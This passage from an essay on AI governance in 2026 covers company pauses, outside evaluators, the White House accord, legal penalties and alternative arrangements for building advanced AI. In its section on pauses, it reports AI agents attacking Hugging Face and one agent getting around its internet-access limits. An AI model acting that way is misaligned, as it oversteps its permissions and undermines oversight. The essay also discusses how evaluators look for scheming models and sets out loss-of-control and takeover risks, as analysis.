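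At best, these arrangements hold a company to its own mission. They give no say to the people, at home or abroad, whose future the company might decide.

### Pledges to pause, and pauses

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible because a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one overtake it. But leading models have usually stayed ahead for only weeks, so the company could rarely be sure it had a significant lead.

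Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some of their work anyway. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training. Also in August, Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused much more of its work after an agent got around the limits on its internet access.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model, planned for November, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

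Pauses are better evidence of restraint than pledges, because a company that pauses loses time to its rivals. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Still, each company chose when to stop and when to resume. It is hard to know whether either would have stopped for six months, or when a rival was about to overtake it.

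Anthropic was also speeding up while Amodei asked the industry to slow down. METR examined the company's research for 11 weeks and found that its models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. At this pace, even if a six-week delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 87 weeks used to.

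Anthropic's own staff also found it hard to say when the company had reached one of its danger thresholds. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

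Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic expressed a similar view in an amended prospectus for its share sale (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It wrote that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first is about the company's overall direction and the second is about a single model.

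The admission may matter more because it came in a prospectus. A company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits and penalties, whereas nobody can sue it for misjudging a threshold in a voluntary policy. Going public will increase the pressure on Anthropic to make money, but it could also make some of the company's statements about risk more reliable.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had promised to build an internal system at least as good at getting around its biological-weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. This promise was much easier to keep than a promise to stop development, because the task was technical and Anthropic lost little of its lead by doing it.

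### Letting outsiders in

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported Amodei's wider call to slow down, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

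Anthropic began a month later. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators who see the evidence can tell the public what they conclude. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customers' data, privileged legal documents and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can remove narrowly defined pieces of information, and METR can object publicly to the removals. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

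METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before this arrangement and is separate from it, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

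His argument is plausible, and it applies to the information outsiders most need. If AI is speeding up AI research, the best evidence of danger will often also show others how to go faster. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator is independent, and Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI called independent assessments critical in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that training encouraged models to undermine their developer, and assess whether anyone could detect a model planning to do so. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo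 can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that they fall well short of what Altman had promised. The trials are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. Most importantly, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said this structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

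The former employees may have grievances, but the terms OpenAI and Apollo published support much of the criticism. OpenAI described these agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen access later. The two pledges seemed nearly identical in September but meant quite different things by November.

### What governments can enforce

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The administration was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at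 the accord's launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord got its first deadlines in December. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

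They won't know whether the assessment is a good one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules about who can do them, but her objection is sound.

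An audit could reveal much less if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and five firms could inspect it. Their chances of catching the flaw are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If a regulator picked a firm at random, a clean report would reduce the chance of a flaw from 20% to 11%. If the developer picked the firm least likely to catch the flaw, a clean report would reduce it only to 18%, even if that firm honestly reported everything it found.

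The federal government has also tried to review the most advanced models before their public release. A draft order in May 2026 would have given it 90 days to do so. Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry, and the order he signed cut the period to 30 days, PPC Land reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the signed version, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that generally welcome regulation can still press for a weaker version of a particular rule, although those who objected to this one included investors such as the former White House adviser David Sacks.

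Some laws carry penalties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models and require a developer to withdraw one from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

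A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in enough to pay California's maximum penalty in about ten minutes and the European maximum in 11 days. A fine of 11 days' revenue might persuade a company to test a chatbot more carefully, but it would hardly deter one that expected to dominate the world economy, which is the case that matters most for the argument about being first.

Europe's regulatory powers also mostly cover models that companies offer on the European market. Anthropic's acceleration came from unreleased AI systems that it used for its own research, and a developer that wanted to start an intelligence explosion or seize power could do so without selling anything. California asks large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but it can't order them to stop using one.

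Amodei has proposed a law that would close this gap, though it won't bind Anthropic until it is passed. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and regulators could block either step. The law would also control the pace of development and limit how far AI may be used to improve itself. Critics could reasonably suspect a leading company of wanting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Even so, the law would bind Anthropic much more tightly than any promise it has made, so the proposal is some evidence that Amodei means what he says.

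No AI law binds both the United States and China, the two countries where one would matter most. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about advanced AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that leads a country to bomb the wrong data centre, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### Who should build it?

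If promises and laws only weakly constrain private companies, it might be better for someone else to build powerful AI, or for no one to build it. The table compares five possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who would control the result | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | The head of government and the project's leaders | The legislature, the courts and the project's staff |
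| Several competing companies | Executives and the largest shareholders | Rivals, regulators and customers |
| An international project | The member governments | One another, through votes and inspections |
| Companies in which anyone can invest | Directors chosen by shareholders around the world | The shareholders and the host government |
| An enforced halt | Nobody yet, though governments would decide when to resume | One another's inspectors |

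The best argument for a national project is that it would put the technology in one place, where a government could protect it from thieves and slow it down without worrying about domestic competitors. A government that voters can remove may also have a better claim to make such decisions than a company's founder. But the project would need a great deal to go right. In Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, list seven challenges for an American one:

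- keep its lead over other countries
- keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome limits on hardware and software
- keep control of its AI
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent its own leaders from seizing power

If each of the seven had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance that all of them would go well is only 48%. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, since a project that never gained a decisive advantage might leave the world much as it is now. The last item is the hardest to fix from inside, because the secrecy that protects the project from spies also hides it from the legislature and the courts.

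Having several competing companies makes it less likely that one person ends up in command, and the companies can push one another to behave better. Altman, for example, matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators although no law required it. The objection is that rivalry also gives each company a reason to weaken such pledges. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how this arrangement could last, because they expect governments to want much more control once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If they are right, the choice is partly about what replaces this arrangement, and a government without plans may end up with a hurried national project.

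An international project could give other countries a reason to support the leader instead of sabotaging it. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested Intelsat as a model. When the satellite network began in 1964, votes depended on how much each member invested, and the American member, Comsat, started with 61%. The United States therefore didn't have to give up its lead to get other countries to join, and its share fell as more of them joined. The United States might accept an AI project on these lines, but it almost certainly wouldn't accept one with equal votes.

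The voting rules gave the other members some power over the United States. Comsat couldn't pass an important decision alone, because that took at least 12.5 percentage points more than its own share of the votes. But the others, with 39% between them, couldn't pass one without Comsat either. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much trouble, but if China responded to an American-led AI project by setting up a rival, there would still be a race, with more countries on each side. Satellites also gave their owners no power over the other members, whereas a country that hosted the data centres could seize a superintelligence regardless of the treaty, unless its partners could physically stop it.

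In 2025, Bostrom proposed a less formal way to spread the benefits. Companies would go on developing AGI under the laws of their host country, but people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. This needs no new institution or treaty, which is its great advantage if powerful AI arrives within a few years. Foreign investors would gain if a company succeeded, so their governments would have less reason to fear it. Anthropic's share sale is a small step in this direction.

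But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and most people in poorer countries own none. Shares also spread profits more reliably than control, as the founders' voting power at Meta and Alphabet shows. A foreign shareholder would depend on courts in the company's home country to make it pay. If the company or its government became powerful enough to ignore those courts, the shares would be worth no more than an unenforceable promise.

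Barnett and Scher prefer an enforced halt. They want countries to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Countries would later use it to halt development, which would resume only when researchers had good reason to think it was safe, possibly after decades. They compare this plan with the alternatives on four risks.

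| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they assume that the halt works. If a halt failed because one country cheated, the risk of war could be high too. A halt would also delay new medicines and other benefits. Its enforcers would need to monitor computing power around the world for as long as it lasted, which is probably why the authors don't rate the risk of lock-in as low. They call a halt hard to implement and "not a complete strategy". Their agenda contains about 400 research questions, many about how to make a halt work.

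Their strongest argument is that people should be able to stop AI development together if they ever decide to, even if they now disagree about whether they should. This ability would be useful under any of the other arrangements. In 2026, each pause depended on the company whose models had caused the worry, and no government could have imposed one on all the other companies at once. Building the ability to do so would take years, and a government that waited until it was sure of the need might find that AI was already doing most of the work of building the next generation of AI.
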